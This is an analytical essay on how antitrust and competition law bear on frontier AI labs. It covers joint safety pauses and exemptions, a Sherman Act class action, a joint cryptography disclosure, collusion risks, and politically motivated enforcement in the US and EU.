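In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. Those evaluators had started work by November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in it, but the mechanism is plausible, and the race model doesn't account for it. It probably works best for precautions that take little time, such as having evaluators on site. These don't make a lab lose its lead, as a long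 pause might.

None of these events followed an order to open a platform. The companies involved were a few very rich labs, and market concentration had not made them cautious. Karpf calls that situation "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

### Are a few companies easier to oversee?

A government can place inspectors in six labs much more easily than in sixty. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord was easy to sign because only a few companies mattered, but their small number did not make it binding.

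Concentration can also weaken regulators. If hospitals, ministries and half the population rely on one assistant, no regulator will want to suspend it, and the company knows this. A threat of suspension is credible when users have three good substitutes. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly has undesirable political and national-security consequences, and that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust cases.

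Oversight depends on how many powerful models there are, not how many assistants. Regulators could supervise a few model developers closely and still let dozens of companies compete for users. Some laws already work roughly like this. Amodei points out, in a post reproduced by The Code, that California's AI safety law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a conflict between limiting steering and limiting misuse. A free model that a school or newspaper can adapt is one of the best protections against a dominant assistant, but criminals can adapt it too. Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can no longer withdraw them or update their safeguards. Supporters value them for the same reason, since no single company can control how people use them. Axios' *OpenAI and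 Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) adds that companies with closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones.

### When competitors agree to be careful

The second objection to strong antitrust law is that it forbids labs from agreeing to slow down together, which is the obvious solution if none will slow down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. Both apply even to companies that aren't dominant. Article 101 exempts an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place.

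*AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. Proposals for cooperation range from sharing windfall profits to helping a competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. This may be lawful as a one-sided promise, but an agreement between two labs to do the same would come close to what competition law exists to prevent.

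The legal risk grows with the effect on what customers can buy.

| What the labs agree to do | Likely effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a security flaw | Hardly any | Low |
| Share methods for testing dangerous abilities | Hardly any, if they leave out business plans | Low |
| Require the same tests before any release | May delay products or shut out small developers | Moderate |
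| Tell each other their release dates | Each can relax if the others are not close | High |
| Slow down or pause training | Customers get better models later | Very high |

In the United States, a good motive does not make the last kind of agreement lawful. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in AI development. The exception in European law leaves more room for the safety argument, but a general halt would have difficulty meeting the condition that real competition remains.

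Uncertainty can deter safer forms of cooperation as well. According to Just Security, US authorities no longer have general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an opinion from them often takes months, which is too long for a lab that has discovered a dangerous flaw. Labs do still cooperate, however. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for cooperation on safety.

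### Exemptions and a lawsuit

Proposals for reform differ mainly in how much they would allow. The mildest request is for clearer rules. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, says "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress on 23 July 2026 would settle how antitrust law applies to collaboration on the risks of the most advanced models. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The bill does not appear to have passed by early December.

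The AI companies also made a much broader request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. As the headline suggests, the administration criticized the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

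By then four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Their class action, filed on 18 September 2026, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

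The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They would still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than merely discussing safety or reaching the same conclusion separately. But even a weak claim for triple damages may lead a company's lawyers to cancel its next safety meeting with the other companies.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies will move their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027 and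 are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Most of this belongs in the low-risk rows of the table. The two labs made the discoveries separately, and a joint warning doesn't deprive their customers of anything. The added safeguards carry more antitrust risk because they limit what both companies' models will do, which might affect cryptographers doing legitimate work. If each company chose its own safeguards, there is no agreement to challenge. The statement mentions no antitrust exemption, which suggests that labs can respond to an urgent danger without one. It is weak evidence about whether they could also agree to a slowdown without one, since neither company agreed to delay building anything.

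The episode also bears on steering, because two companies and a government decided together what the public would learn about a flaw that affects nearly everyone. Withholding the details was sensible in this case, since publishing them would have helped attackers. But companies and governments could use the same arrangement to withhold information with less justification, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

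### Safety as a cover for collusion

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has some precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust to agree not to clean it better than the law required. The meetings had a respectable purpose, and some of the cooperation was lawful.

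AI labs have similar temptations. A pause lets the leading company save money while keeping its lead. Some cooperation between labs already serves both commercial and security interests. Since spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

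Amodei replies that his preferred version would hurt the leaders, because it would slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unrestricted. That would be an unusual design for a cartel, but the leaders would help define "the very best models" and could agree on a pace that suited them.

A law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress limits how fast companies may develop AI, the companies don't need to agree with each other, and American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. Amodei moved toward this approach in November, when he proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits. Companies could still try to shape the law to keep others out, which critics call regulatory capture, but legislators would have to debate it in public and could be voted out. A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous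 flaws would still be useful, because it would let labs warn each other quickly without letting them decide together how fast their products improve.

### When the enforcer has political aims

The third objection is that governments can misuse competition law for political ends. Competition authorities choose which companies to investigate and on what terms to approve mergers, so companies that depend on those decisions have a reason to please the authorities. If those companies also control what people read, an authority with political aims can influence the information they provide.

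The most relevant evidence comes from the FTC, which in February 2025 asked the public for accounts of "censorship" by technology platforms, such as banning users or making their posts harder to find because of their views. It also asked whether a lack of competition had made this possible. That question is fair and close to the concern with steering, because a user of a dominant platform has no alternative. But a platform's choice of what to show is also a form of speech, and the US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a government may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

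A merger settlement can get around that limit. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, on the condition that Omnicom would not agree with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual advertisers may still decide where their advertisements appear.

The FTC's condition has a basis in antitrust theory. Competitors that jointly refuse to deal with someone may break the law, and fewer large agencies could coordinate such a boycott more easily. Advertising also pays for much of the news, so a boycott can determine which outlets survive. However, the condition singles out political boycotts, which had become a grievance of the president's supporters. With billions of dollars at stake, Omnicom had a strong incentive to accept the condition without a fight, and no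 judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed it.

Courts can stop cruder attempts to misuse antitrust for political ends. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's network X. In August, after Media Matters had already had to pay lawyers, a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

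European officials can also misuse regulatory powers for political ends. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, wrote to Elon Musk about his legal duties shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with his colleagues.

### Tariffs and the DMA

Governments can also use trade policy to weaken another country's competition rules. In February 2025 the White House said it would scrutinise the DMA and the Digital Services Act under a policy against foreign rules that burden American companies. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital market regulations. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested in Brussels that the EU could get a deal on steel and aluminium if it reconsidered its digital rules.

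The DMA's thresholds depend on size, but six of the seven gatekeepers are American or belong to an American group, and American critics complain that the law punishes one country's success. Many of the companies that gain from enforcement are also American. OpenAI and the Californian developer of Poke returned to WhatsApp because of a European order against Meta.

The effect of the pressure is unclear. The Commission still fined Google in July 2026 and ordered it to open Android and its search data. Its fines have been far below the legal maximum, but that could reflect either fear of tariffs or caution about appeals. If a future agreement traded away the Android decision for lower tariffs on European steel, negotiators would have decided, without considering users, which assistants can compete on Europeans' phones.

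### Private or public power

Weakening competition law would not remove political pressure on platforms. A president could still threaten a company through taxes, contracts or tariffs, and one company with a dominant assistant is easier to pressure than six competitors. Private control is also dangerous, because an owner can quietly slant an assistant's answers without having to give reasons, face a court or win an election. Government steering is worse in one respect, because a state can punish people who refuse to comply.

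A practical safeguard is to ask whether an official could enforce an order without considering anyone's opinions. The WhatsApp order passes this test because an official can restore a competitor's access without judging what its assistant tells people. The measures on Android features and search data also pass. The Omnicom condition fails because someone has to decide when a boycott is political.

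The EU's risk assessments for ChatGPT fail too, at least in part, because the Commission must judge whether slanted answers endanger an election. So the laws that most directly address platforms' steering of information also give officials the most room to steer it themselves. Independent auditors and published methods would reduce this risk by letting outsiders repeat a test and check whether the Commission had treated left-wing and right-wing slants alike.
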